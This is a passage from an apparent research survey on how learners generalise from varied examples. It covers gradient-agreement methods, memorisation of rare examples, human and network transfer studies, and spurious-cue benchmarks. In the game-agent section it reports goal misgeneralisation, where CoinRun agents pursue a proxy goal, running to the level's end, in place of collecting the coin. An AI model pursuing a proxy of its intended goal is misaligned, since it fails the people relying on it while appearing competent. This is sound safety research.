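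They tested the AND-mask on artificial data with a true rule that was the same in every environment. The rule was hard to learn because the two classes formed interlocking spirals, but each environment also had its own easy shortcut. In a simple version with two environments, a vertical line separated the classes in one and a horizontal line did so in the other. When the data are pooled, a single diagonal line through the shortcut features separates the classes in both, although neither environment alone would lead to that line. On test data with random shortcuts, training with the AND-mask reached perfect accuracy, while several standard methods for preventing overfitting and two other methods that used the environment labels did not.

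The mask also worked on photographs when the researchers treated each one as its own environment. When the labels were random, requiring slightly more agreement quickly stopped the network from memorising them. With the original labels, the network still learned and did well on new photographs. In a third test, the researchers trained networks to imitate an expert player on 64 levels of a video game. The best runs with the mask imitated the expert more closely on new levels than the best runs without it.

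In the linear model above, the mask would delete private features instead of diluting them, because only one example's gradient changes each feature's weight. With ten examples, the prediction for a new case would rise from 0.53 to 1. But the mask would keep a constant accident, because every example's gradient changes its weight in the same direction, and the prediction for a new case would still be no higher than 0.10. The mask depends on variety in the data just as ordinary training does, so it would not have helped the game agents that learned a constant accident.

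If gradients are strictly required to agree, a few mislabelled or unusual examples can block a useful change. *SAND-mask* (2021) describes how training can get stuck in "dead zones", and proposes a gradual version of the AND-mask that also considers whether the environments' gradients are similar in size. Parascandolo and colleagues themselves think the AND-mask is unlikely to be practical for every application.

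### When a rare feature is worth keeping

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a learner often needs to keep features that only one example supports. Suppose a training set of dog photographs includes one hairless dog. If hairless dogs are merely rare, more will turn up later, and a learner that has memorised the photograph will be more likely to recognise them.

Feldman defines a label as memorised if a learner usually gives it after training on the full data but usually doesn't when that example is left out. He assumes that each category is a mixture of many kinds, some common and most rare, and that a learner often can't label a kind correctly until it has seen at least one example of it.

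With *n* training examples, a kind that makes up about 1/*n* of all cases will often appear only once. Some much rarer cases will also appear once and may never appear again. Memorising an example of the more common kind helps, while memorising one of the rarer cases makes almost no difference. A learner that has seen one example of each can't tell them apart, so its best policy is to memorise both.

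He calculates how much not doing so increases the error rate in a case with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are each the only one of their kind. With ten equally common labels, a learner that doesn't fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate of about 15%.

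Some evidence for this comes from real images. Feldman describes later work in which he and Zhang found memorised examples in several standard image collections. Some were mislabelled or very odd, while others were correctly labelled but unusual. Networks trained without the memorised examples were significantly less accurate. Feldman also cites differentially private training, which strictly limits how much any one example can affect a model. On photographs of house numbers, it reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for ordinary training. But private training also adds random noise, so reduced memorisation may explain only part of that difference.

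The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that memorisation can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how well the theory applies to more typical data. But *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

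Feldman's argument implies that the diluted private features in the linear model can be worth keeping. They do no harm to a new case that lacks them, and they help when a new case shares one that is relevant to its label. A method that deletes every feature found in only one example would remove what the model learned from the hairless dog as well as from the mislabelled 7. This may partly explain why models trained with the median failed to learn so many of the hardest photographs.

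### What changes in a deeper network

Every update in a deep network is an average of the examples' gradients, so changes shared across examples still add up. But the rest of the derivation assumes a fixed list of features with separate weights that start at zero. A deep network builds its own features during training, and an example's gradient for one weight depends on the values of the others. Two examples may therefore have similar gradients early in training and different ones later.

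Chatterjee and Zielinski train a very small network that multiplies each feature by two weights, one after the other. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the value of the other, so both grow faster as they get larger. With four training examples, the shared feature's early lead grows until the network barely uses the private features. On a new example, this network gets very close to 1, while the linear model got only 0.8.

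The same feedback can work against the shared feature. Consider this network trained in small steps on the earlier setup, where the private features are three times as prominent as the shared one, with all weights starting at 0.01. If it is trained on one example, it predicts less than 0.01 for a new case, compared with 0.10 for the linear model. If it is trained on ten, it predicts more than 0.99, compared with 0.53. The shared feature dominates once there are more than three examples, because averaging then makes the push on each private feature weaker than the push on the shared one. Averaging doesn't weaken the push on an accidental feature of size 3 that is the same in every example, so that feature always dominates and the prediction for a new case stays below 0.01 however many examples there are.

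The result also depends on the initial weights. In another small network, one neuron receives both the shared and the private features, and the other receives only the private ones. Chatterjee and Zielinski found that the first neuron came to dominate even when the second started with ten or twenty times its weight. When the second neuron's initial weight was large enough, however, it stayed dominant and the network did badly on a new example.

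In fine-tuning, features from a model's earlier training can help it find a rule that the new examples share, but they can also make memorisation easier. Zielinski and colleagues trained one network on ImageNet with the correct labels and then on random labels. That network took 62 passes through the data to reach 90% accuracy on the random labels, compared with 81 for a network that started from scratch.

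### Shortcuts that a network learns first

Zielinski and colleagues conclude that networks learn common patterns first, and that these are usually simple too. Others think that networks learn simple patterns first, then more complex ones. On one version of that view, hard photographs are those that need a finer boundary between categories, so a network trained on them should handle easy photographs well. But a network trained only on hard photographs recognised 44% of new easy ones, compared with 85% for a network trained on easy photographs.

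*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) constructs a case in which gradient descent learns the simpler pattern first, although that pattern holds in fewer examples. Each example is a list of +1s and −1s. The correct label depends on whether the first two numbers are the same or different, so neither number predicts it alone. The third number is a shortcut that matches the label in most examples but not all.

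They prove that a network with one hidden layer learns the shortcut first, and that its reliance on the shortcut initially grows exponentially. Once the network classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin, those examples produce only small gradients, so learning slows before the network has picked up the true rule. If exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, the network ends up right on almost all examples where the shortcut works and wrong on almost all the others. This happens even with about as many training examples as the network would need to learn the rule if there were no shortcut.

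Chatterjee and his colleagues could reply that "common" refers to gradients, and that early in training the examples' gradients are probably more similar for the shortcut than for the rule. The result would then be consistent with their hypothesis, but one couldn't predict which feature a network will learn first just by counting how many examples have it.

The proof that the shortcut comes to dominate applies only when exceptions become vanishingly rare as the lists get longer. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when a fixed share of examples are exceptions, the network eventually learns the true rule as well but retains the shortcut. Similarly, in the linear model, a few examples without the accident greatly reduced the model's reliance on it but did not eliminate it.

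Another approach is to make networks learn more than the easiest features. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, reports that training for diverse features overcame misleading correlations in simple settings. On image tasks, combining networks trained to represent examples differently from one another worked better than combining ones that differed only by chance. In language modelling, Yunis found no version of the method that beat this baseline.

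## People and networks trained on the same tasks

The experiments with stories tested only people, and those with gradients tested only networks. A few researchers have given people and networks the same task, which can test whether variety helps both in the same way and whether people need fewer examples.

### Judging the tilt of a striped pattern

Practice at a visual task usually transfers poorly. People who practise judging the tilt of a striped pattern get better at it, but the improvement can disappear when the stripes become wider or the pattern moves to another part of the visual field. A team in Göttingen tested whether varied practice improves transfer (results announced in 2023 by idw, a German science news service).

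Twenty-eight people practised judging whether a patch of stripes was tilted clockwise or anticlockwise from a reference. Two groups always saw stripes of one width (strictly, one spatial frequency, the number of stripes per degree of the visual field). The other two saw three widths in random order. In each pair, one group had to detect tilt differences of 0.5 to 2.75 degrees and the other 3 to 5.25 degrees. Every session had 441 trials, and the groups needed about the same number of days of training, so the varied groups got about as much practice as the others.

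All four groups improved, by amounts that did not differ significantly. The team then tested everyone on a width that nobody had practised. They used an index that is positive when the improvement fails to carry over, and zero or negative when it carries over fully. On the harder task, the index was 0.35 for people who had practised with one width and −0.56 for people who had practised with three. The three-width group did better on the new width than on the old ones. On the easier task, the improvement carried over in both groups.

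The new width lay between two of the three practised ones, so people in the varied groups might simply have interpolated between them. To check this, a further group practised with three widths that were all narrower than the new one, and they also transferred better than people who had practised with one width. The practised width closest to the new one was the same for both groups, so greater similarity to the test can't explain the difference.

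Next, the team moved the pattern eight degrees across the visual field. The index was 0.72 and 0.50 for the two groups that had practised with one width, and −0.20 and −0.31 for the two that had practised with three. Varying the width somehow made people rely less on the pattern's location. This is surprising because the pattern had stayed in one place throughout everyone's training, so the eliminating learner would have kept this incidental location in its rule.

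The team proposes that training on varied stripe widths shifts learning towards cells in later stages of the visual system. Cells in the early stages respond to stripes of a particular width in a small part of the visual field. Some later cells respond to tilt whatever the width, and they also cover a larger area, so a shift towards them would make people rely less on location too. The team inferred this shift from people's answers and did not record from the cells.

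To study what might happen inside a learner during such training, the researchers gave the same four kinds of training to a version of AlexNet already trained to recognise ordinary photographs, repeating each kind 25 times. As with people, networks trained on three widths transferred better to a new width than networks trained on one, this time on both the easier and the harder task.

The team then measured invariance, or how similar a network's response to a given tilt stayed when the width changed. Invariance grew during training, especially in the last layer and when the training widths varied. Networks with more invariance transferred better. On the harder task, the correlation between invariance and transfer was weak in the first of the five layers (0.30) but between 0.85 and 0.89 in the others. On the easier task, it was at least 0.78 in every layer. The number of units tuned to a particular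 width fell, which is evidence against the idea that the networks learned each width separately.

The proposed mechanism resembles the averaging of gradients. A unit that responds to tilt at any width is active on every trial, so training adjusts it more often than a unit tuned to one of three widths, which is active on only some trials.

The network results are weaker evidence for the effect of variety than the human results. Each training step used 60 images for the varied networks and 20 for the others, so in total the varied networks trained on 21,600 images and the others on 7,200. The correlations between invariance and transfer also seem to combine networks from both kinds of training. If varied training increases invariance and separately improves transfer, the two will correlate even if neither affects the other.

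The team's laboratory later compared two other irrelevant properties, the pattern's phase and its contrast. In *Task-Irrelevant Phase but not Contrast Variability Unlocks Generalization in Visual Perceptual Learning*, 29 people each did 4,000 training trials. The researchers predicted a difference between the two properties because cells that ignore contrast appear earlier in the visual system than cells that ignore phase. At a distant location, the smallest tilt people could detect fell by 1.99 degrees after training with varied phase and by 1.31 degrees after training with varied contrast. Both groups therefore improved there, but no group trained with both properties fixed, so the experiment can't show how much either kind of variety helped compared with none.

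It also seems at odds with the first experiment, in which phase varied at random for all four groups. That was evidently not enough for two of the groups, which still failed to transfer to a new location. The two results may not conflict, because the experiments differed in the pattern's position and the measure of improvement.

### A puzzle whose irrelevant features never changed

In the experiment on stripe width, the researchers deliberately varied an irrelevant property. In *What underlies rapid learning and systematic generalization in humans?*, Nam and McClelland instead kept several irrelevant properties fixed throughout training, then changed them to see whether people and a network had learned to rely on them.

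The task is a simplified form of Sudoku, in which every row, column and 3×3 box of a grid must contain each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. The player must work out which digit goes in one marked cell of a highlighted row or column. The answer is the digit that the rest of the grid rules out of every other empty cell in that row or column. Each puzzle also includes a decoy, a digit that appears as often as the answer but could still go in another of those cells.

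The researchers recruited 271 adults with no apparent experience of Sudoku. A tutorial took them through a single puzzle, explaining each step but never stating a general rule. Participants then tried 25 practice puzzles, with an explanation after each mistake. For each person, all these puzzles had the same highlighted row or column and the same marked cell, and the answer and decoy always came from the same four digits. These features were incidental to the task, and the 64 test puzzles changed them in different combinations.

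Only about a third of the people (88) were solving the puzzles reliably by the end of practice. Most of the others seem to have guessed between the answer and the decoy, which gave them the right digit half the time.

Nam and McClelland (2024), in *Systematic Human Learning and Generalization From a Brief Tutorial With Explanatory Feedback*, estimate that 35% of those who succeeded were using a correct method from the first practice puzzle, 55% by the third and 94% by the tenth. In the test, new digits had no measurable effect on their accuracy or speed. Switching from a row to a column, or the reverse, slowed their correct answers from about 20 seconds to 24 in the first 16 test puzzles and may have slightly reduced their accuracy, but both effects soon faded.

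These people had therefore learned a method that didn't depend on features that were the same in every puzzle they had seen. They could not have learned from the examples alone that those features were irrelevant, so they must have got this from the explanations or from what they knew beforehand.

For comparison, the researchers trained a network designed for Sudoku on the same narrow range of puzzles. It needed 300 different puzzles, seen tens of thousands of times in total, to become about as accurate as the successful people. Its design applies the same weights to every cell, so it handled new rows, columns and cells almost perfectly. But it solved no puzzles with new digits.

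The researchers then changed the network so that it also treated all digits alike. It now needed only 25 puzzles and had no trouble with new digits, but it still required about 40,000 presentations, or 1,600 per puzzle.

With the right assumption built in, the network needed only a twelfth as many different puzzles, the same number that people had for practice, but it still needed repetition. However, the network learned only from the correct answers, whereas people also got explanations. Nam and McClelland expect that most people would learn far more slowly, if at all, without explanations, but they did not test this. The comparison also leaves out the two thirds of people who did not learn the method during practice, and including them would make the average person look much less efficient.

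### Schooling and being able to explain the method

Success was closely linked to the mathematics people had taken at secondary school. None of the 40 people who said they had taken neither algebra nor geometry became reliable solvers; at the overall rate, about 13 would have. Of those who had taken both, 44% became reliable solvers. Years of education predicted much less, accounting for about 3% of the variation in the number of puzzles people solved.

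The puzzle involves no arithmetic, so an algebra course does not teach its method. Nam and McClelland suggest that algebra teaches people to treat a particular number as standing for any number. This would explain why changing the digits made no difference. It would also explain why people slowed down briefly when they had to switch between rows and columns, which school mathematics rarely requires. But people chose their own courses, and those who take algebra and geometry may differ from others in ways that help with puzzles.

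After the test, people tried one more puzzle and explained how they had done it. Two raters judged the explanations of those who got it right. Of the ratings for consistently successful people, 79% were "valid method", compared with 12% for people who had been guessing. The raters judged no successful person's explanation clearly invalid, although some were too vague to classify. In the later paper, Nam and McClelland add that successful people who described a valid method tended to do better on the changed puzzles than those whose descriptions were vague.

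People may have transferred the method because they had put it into words, or they may have been able to describe it because they had understood it. In the story experiments, students who could write out the general plan often failed to think of it when they needed it. In the puzzle experiment, each new puzzle looked much like the last, so people did not have to recognise that the method applied.

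### Which learner does better depends on the category

Comparing networks with young children reduces the influence of schooling, though the children still bring earlier learning to the task. In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) taught categories of invented objects to 24 children aged five to seven and to an image-recognition network. Each category depended on the objects' shape, surface pattern or size. Learners saw six pairs of objects, with labels on one, three or all six pairs, and then had to pick out category members from new objects.

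The researchers also varied how easy it was to see which feature defined a category. In well-aligned pairs, two members of a category differed in colour, which showed that colour was irrelevant, while a member and a non-member differed only in the defining feature. In poorly aligned pairs, two members had the same colour, and a member and a non-member differed in several ways at once.

| Category defined by | Pairs | Children, 1 label | Network, 1 label | Children, 6 labels | Network, 6 labels |
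|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Well aligned | 100% | 53% | 96% | 80% |
| Shape | Poorly aligned | 79% | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Pattern | Well aligned | 100% | 68% | 100% | 90% |
| Pattern | Poorly aligned | 81% | 72% | 82% | 93% |
| Size | Well aligned | 69% | 91% | 100% | 90% |
| Size | Poorly aligned | 56% | 100% | 48% | 100% |

Each learner did well when the category depended on a feature it already tended to use. If the researchers had tested only shape, they might have concluded that children can learn from one label while networks need more than six. But when they tested size with poorly aligned pairs, the network learned perfectly from one label and the children were no better than chance after six.

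Overall, the children were about 20 percentage points less accurate with poorly aligned pairs. This supports the idea that varying an irrelevant colour helps learners ignore it. But poor alignment also added differences between members and non-members, and the study can't separate the two effects. More labels made no reliable difference to the children overall. They did help the network, except with size, which it had already learned, and with the shapes in poorly aligned pairs.

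The table is better for comparing patterns than exact scores. Each figure for the children comes from only about eight of them. The children's score is the share of category members they found, whereas the network's score also counts how often it correctly rejected other objects. When a pair had no labels, the researchers gave the network the correct answer about whether the two objects belonged together, but told the children only to look at them.

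### When varied practice fails

Psychologists have studied varied practice far more in people alone than in people and networks trained on the same tasks. Raviv and colleagues found that learning often starts more slowly with varied material, so a teacher who judges a lesson by how well students do during it will tend to prefer uniform examples.

In an experiment that Gorman describes, Catalano and Kleiner asked people to press a button at the moment the last in a row of lights came on. Some practised with the lights moving at one speed, and others with four. The group that practised with four speeds did worse during practice. Both groups were then tested at speeds outside the practised range. Their performance declined as the speeds got further from those they had practised, but it declined much more slowly for the group that had practised with four.

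Varied practice doesn't always slow people down at the start. In the stripe experiment, people who practised with three widths improved about as much as those who practised with one. In a study of anagrams, people who saw three different scrambles of each word solved more of them by the end of practice than people who saw the same scramble three times. They also did better in the test, even when the people who had practised a single scramble were tested on that same scramble.

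In another experiment, Kerr and Booth had children throw beanbags at a target they couldn't see. One group practised from three feet away, and the other from two and four feet. Twelve weeks later, the second group was more accurate from three feet, a distance it had never practised. Willey and Liu ran a similar experiment with adults, who practised much more. Their varied group did better at new distances but had no advantage at the distance the uniform group had practised. Gorman points out that few researchers test the uniform group on exactly what it practised, and that it's unclear whether this is because they think the design is too risky or because journals don't publish the failures.

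Studies that test people on both old and new examples often find a trade-off. Wahlheim and colleagues taught people to classify birds by showing them either a few birds many times or many birds a few times. Seeing more birds helped people classify new ones, while repetition helped them classify the ones they had studied.

Over nine weeks, Perry and colleagues taught infants the names of several categories, using three objects for each. The three objects were very similar for some infants and very different for others. All the infants learned the names of those objects, but the ones who had seen varied objects were better at extending the names to new ones. Because the number of examples was the same for both groups, this is better evidence than the bird study that variety itself helps.

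Other experiments have found that varied training doesn't help, or that it does harm. Braithwaite and Goldstone taught people about sampling with replacement, in which an item that has been chosen can be chosen again. Some people studied problems with similar settings, such as people choosing objects, and others studied problems with different settings. Those who already knew something about the topic learned more from the varied problems, but those who knew little learned more from the similar ones.

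Braithwaite and Goldstone suggested that people benefit from varied examples only if they can see what the examples have in common. They tested this by first giving some people a short lesson about the underlying structure. Those people benefited more from varied problems, while the others did better with similar ones. Del Rey and colleagues similarly found that athletes did best on new versions of a timing task after varied practice, while people with little experience of sport did best after uniform practice.

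The same difficulty arose with the convergence stories, where a second story did little for unaided transfer unless people compared it with the first. In the linear model, averaging makes use of a shared feature without a separate step to identify it as shared. People may need some knowledge before variety can help them.

Even when variety helps, people may not have learned to ignore an irrelevant feature. In *An instance-based model account of the benefits of varied practice in visuomotor skills*, Gorman and Goldstone (2022) point out that much of this research has not accounted for differences in how similar varied and uniform training are to the test. Someone who has practised at several distances is more likely to have practised at one close to the test distance, and could succeed by repeating what worked there.

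Variety may also make people less discriminating in general. Hahn and colleagues taught people categories, then let them answer that a new item belonged to no category they had learned. Those who had learned from more varied examples accepted items further from anything they had seen. In the model that best fitted their answers, they were less sensitive to differences between items, which also accounted for their poorer memory of which items they had studied. Such learners will make mistakes when those differences matter, though they will transfer well otherwise.

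### Do people really need fewer examples?

Most of the people who succeeded in the puzzle study did so within ten practice puzzles, whereas the original network needed 300. The adults had been learning for decades, while the network started from nothing. The usual argument is therefore that the gap may not show that people learn more efficiently from examples, and that they should be compared with a model that has also learned a great deal beforehand.

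Nam and McClelland argue from their results that years of instruction and practice teach people to learn a method quickly and apply it widely. Everyone who had taken neither algebra nor geometry failed, which supports this argument. But more than half of those who had taken both also failed, so schooling alone was not enough.

Perry's study of infants is evidence that people can acquire useful assumptions from varied examples. Infants who learned from very different objects began to extend names by shape for new solid objects but not for non-solid ones. Those who learned from similar objects tended to extend names by shape too widely. A child who later learns a word from one example may therefore be relying on many earlier ones. Networks can acquire such assumptions too. Qiu and Leong cite work in which simple networks acquired a preference for shape after seeing three or four examples.

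None of this rules out inborn assumptions. Nam and McClelland accept that such assumptions may be useful for basic perception and movement, but doubt that they can explain how people master recent inventions such as reading and mathematics.

The studies that trained people and networks on the same task don't answer the question. The network in the stripe experiment had already learned from photographs, partly to mimic an adult's visual system. But the researchers could not easily convert its training steps into human trials, so they could not say whether people or the network needed fewer. Qiu and Leong leave the effects of earlier training on photographs to future work.

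A large language model would start the puzzle with much more prior learning, including an ability to follow written explanations. But its training data would probably include text about Sudoku. Nam and McClelland turned away 1,714 of the 1,985 people who entered their study because they had, or seemed to have, experience with Sudoku, and they note that online tutorials often state this method as a general rule. A fairer test would use a puzzle invented after the model's training, give people and the model the same tutorial, and then change the features that were the same in every example.

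## Game agents trained on varied levels that share one accident

Video games allow the same kind of test as the Sudoku puzzles on a much larger scale, because a program can generate any number of different levels while keeping one feature fixed.

Game-playing programs, called agents, usually learn by reinforcement learning. The agent acts without being shown the right moves and sometimes receives a reward. Training adjusts its parameters by gradient descent to make actions that led to reward more likely.

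### What more levels did

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, avoiding obstacles that kill it on contact. The coin is the only reward. A program generates each level from a number, and the levels vary in length, height and obstacles.

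The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply. They trained each agent for 256 million time steps, then tested it on new levels. They did this with a simple three-layer network and with a deeper one. The table shows success rates for some of the sets.

| Training levels | Simple network, training levels | Simple network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
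|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 73% | 98% | 85% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

After training on 100 levels, both networks failed on a third of new ones. After training on 4,000, the deeper network did much better than the other, so its design helped only when there were enough different levels to learn from.

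The amount of training was fixed and the same program generated every set of levels, so the improvement came from seeing more distinct levels, with fewer repetitions of each, rather than from greater differences between levels.

OpenAI's post about CoinRun, *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, describes the failure as latching onto the specifics of the training levels. The agent with an unlimited supply of levels played about two million, so an agent with only 100 must have played each one roughly 20,000 times, which is plenty of practice to learn which moves work at each spot in each level. The agents had no memory of earlier frames, so they could not have replayed a list of moves from start to finish. They would have had to recognise a particular scene and make the move that had worked there.

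The researchers did not directly test what the agents had memorised, but two of their other results fit this account. Replacing some of the agent's moves with random ones during training improved its success on new levels, as one would expect if random moves divert it from a memorised route. Covering random patches of the screen with random colours also helped, perhaps by making individual scenes harder to recognise. However, Cobbe and colleagues cite earlier maze experiments in which adding randomness often failed to prevent memorisation.

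In a harder version of the game, with several coins scattered around each level, training on more levels even raised agents' average score on the training levels, from 10.4 with 1,600 levels to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. The researchers suggest that a larger set includes more easy levels, where agents can learn skills they then use on harder ones.

### The feature that never varied

In the original game, the coin was always at the far end of the level. An agent that had learned to collect coins and one that had learned to run right would both have done well on new levels, so even a 98% success rate could not show which of the two an agent had learned.

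Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 generated games, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* to give agents more diverse training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels of Procgen's version of CoinRun with the coin at the far end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

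An agent can also pick up a coin just because it lies on the way. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), measured how often this happens. A program that only moved or jumped to the right at random got the moved coin in 55.50% of levels, and a trained agent got it in 59.13%. The trained agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

The coin was always next to a wall as well as to the right, so the agent could have learned to rely on either accident. Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. But a second part of the network, which estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest values just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference to those values. The agent's movements and its reward estimates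 had therefore come to depend on different accidents in the same levels.

The researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation. The agent earns little reward in the changed environment but still acts competently, as if it were maximising some other reward. To make "as if" precise, they compare the explanation that the agent is heading for some goal with the explanation that it reacts to whatever is in front of it by fixed rules. The failure counts as goal misgeneralisation if the reward is low and the agent's path is more probable under the goal explanation.

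They tried this definition on artificial paths in a grid of 400 squares. When the goal moved but the path still led to its old position, the calculated probability that the path was goal-directed was 0.9999. For paths that wandered at random unless they crossed a memorised route, it was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for CoinRun the researchers relied on watching the agents.

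"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" argues that goal misgeneralisation requires two conditions. Training must be varied enough for the agent's skills to carry over to new environments, and something other than the intended goal must coincide with reward in training but not afterwards. Training that varies other features but leaves this coincidence intact can therefore make the failure possible. The CoinRun agents learned from varied levels to cross unfamiliar ones safely, but not to seek the coin.

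### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues then randomized the coin's position in some of the training levels. Randomizing it in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents missed the coin and ran to the end, and randomizing it in more levels reduced this further.

Two per cent of 100,000 levels is still about 2,000. In the linear model, too, the result depended mostly on how many examples lacked the accident.

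The training levels may not need to cover every possible coin position. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment but varied the range of positions instead. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level also did well when tested with coins anywhere in the level.

A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues was less encouraging. They trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and when they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around that corner, using a larger region for each successive agent. Performance improved as the region grew, but agents continued to rely on location until the region was quite large. How much an accident has to vary evidently depends on the game.

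In another maze, the agent learned to find a randomly placed yellow line. At test time, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red line, and the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. Training hadn't shown whether colour or shape mattered, so the agent's preference for colour came from its inductive bias. Teaching it to find lines would have required varying their colour.

Researchers have since studied training sets in which informative levels are even rarer. If the coin is out of place in one level in a thousand, an agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.1% of the available reward, so ordinary training does little to change its behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies methods that choose training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. An agent that ignores the coin has high regret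 wherever the coin has moved, so these methods should show it such levels more often. The paper calls them a promising way to prevent goal misgeneralisation, but they can only choose among levels that the program can generate, so they would not help if the program always put the coin at the end.

In all these experiments, the researchers changed features they already suspected. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies whether an agent's behaviour in new environments can be predicted from its training. It compares more than 100 training procedures, testing the agents from each in more than 250 changed environments. According to the paper, little is known about how several stages of training, each with its own goal, combine to shape an agent's behaviour.

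### Measuring how much the accidents vary

The CoinRun results suggest that one should measure variety in the accidental features themselves. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a measure for data from several environments, where the true features have the same relation to the right answer in every environment but the accidental features behave differently.

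In the simplest case, one takes the average of each accidental feature in each environment and finds the gap between the highest and lowest averages. The diversity measure, γ, is the largest of these gaps:

γ = max over features (highest environment average − lowest environment average)

Suppose two towns supply photographs of dogs. Grass appears in 20% of one town's photographs and 80% of the other's, while collars appear in 90% of each town's. Then γ is 0.6, entirely because of the grass. Collars are equally common in both towns, just as they would be if γ were zero.

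Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that even when γ is large, some accidental features, or combinations of them, can stay almost unchanged. Their full analysis therefore also uses the variation in whichever combination varies least, which is zero in the dog example. CoinRun has the same problem because its layouts varied a great deal but the coin's position did not vary at all.

When the variation does reach every combination, Zhou and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

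*k*(*d* − *k*) / (*E*γ²)

where *d* is the total number of features, *k* the number of true ones and *E* the number of environments. A sixfold increase in γ therefore reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of 36. But if the accidental features relate to the answer in the same way in every environment, no number of examples is enough to identify the true features.

They also ran tests on artificial data, usually with four environments and 20 features, four of them true. The score is the share of the true features among those the method selected.

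| What changed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity γ, from 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Number of examples, from 200 to 2,000 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Number of true features, from 8 to 3 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Strength of the signal relative to noise, from 1 to 10 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Choosing four of the 20 features at random would score 0.20 on average, so the method apparently did no better than chance when γ was 0.1. It made no mistakes when γ was 0.6.

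Zhou and colleagues conclude that diversity matters most and that more examples add little once diversity is high. The table alone doesn't establish that diversity matters most. Increasing either diversity or the number of examples raised the score to its maximum, and the gain from diversity was larger because it started from a lower score. The size of each gain also depends on the range the researchers chose to test.

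More examples still helped a lot at moderate diversity. In another test, the researchers trained networks on coloured digits, where colour predicted the label more reliably in some environments than in others. With γ at 0.4, increasing the training set from 500 images to 2,000 raised an ordinarily trained network's accuracy from 69% to 90% on data with a different colour pattern. A network that saw the digits in grey, and so could not use colour, improved from 82% to 93%.

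The researchers also report better results with higher diversity on photographs of birds and faces. But in those experiments, "high diversity" meant removing a correlation that had been strong in all the environments. The results therefore show that weaker accidental correlations do less harm, but they don't show that varying the correlations between environments helps.

Even with enough diversity, finding the true features can take a lot of computation. On the hardest artificial data, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as an exhaustive search, which tries every possible combination. Zhou and colleagues also prove that, if an unproven assumption about a related problem holds, then for some data no fast method can succeed with as few examples as an exhaustive search. In such cases, a practical learner may still rely on an accidental feature even when the data rule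 it out.

### Training against many misleading cues

These methods require training data in which the relevant accidental feature varies. A model that had learned not to rely on accidental features in general would not need such data. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* whether training on many kinds of misleading cue produces such a model.

One study examined models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. In one example, a model given a picture of a person with an umbrella answers that it is raining, although the sun is shining. To find such cases, the researchers collected 11,225 mistakes that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had made on 55,911 questions. GPT-4o and then human reviewers selected the 194 mistakes that seemed due to a misleading cue.

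For each of these, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without. They kept a case only if one or more of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate on the images with the cue. The resulting benchmark, SpuriVerse, has 124 kinds of misleading cue, each with one original image and ten generated ones.

All 15 models tested scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing on the original images. The researchers had started from questions that GPT-4o got wrong, so this doesn't mean that models usually do worse than chance when a cue misleads them.

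They then fine-tuned two smaller models, Llama and Qwen, on most of the kinds and tested them on the rest. The table shows their accuracy on the original images of those unseen kinds and on ordinary questions from the same sources.

| Fine-tuned on | Llama, unseen cues | Llama, ordinary | Qwen, unseen cues | Qwen, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| One original image per kind | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
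| Ten generated images per kind | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated and ordinary images | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |
| Ordinary images only | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |

Training on the generated images roughly doubled accuracy on unseen cues. Each test used only about 25 original images, but the researchers repeated it with five different splits, and the gains were far larger than the variation between splits. But both models became much less accurate on ordinary questions.

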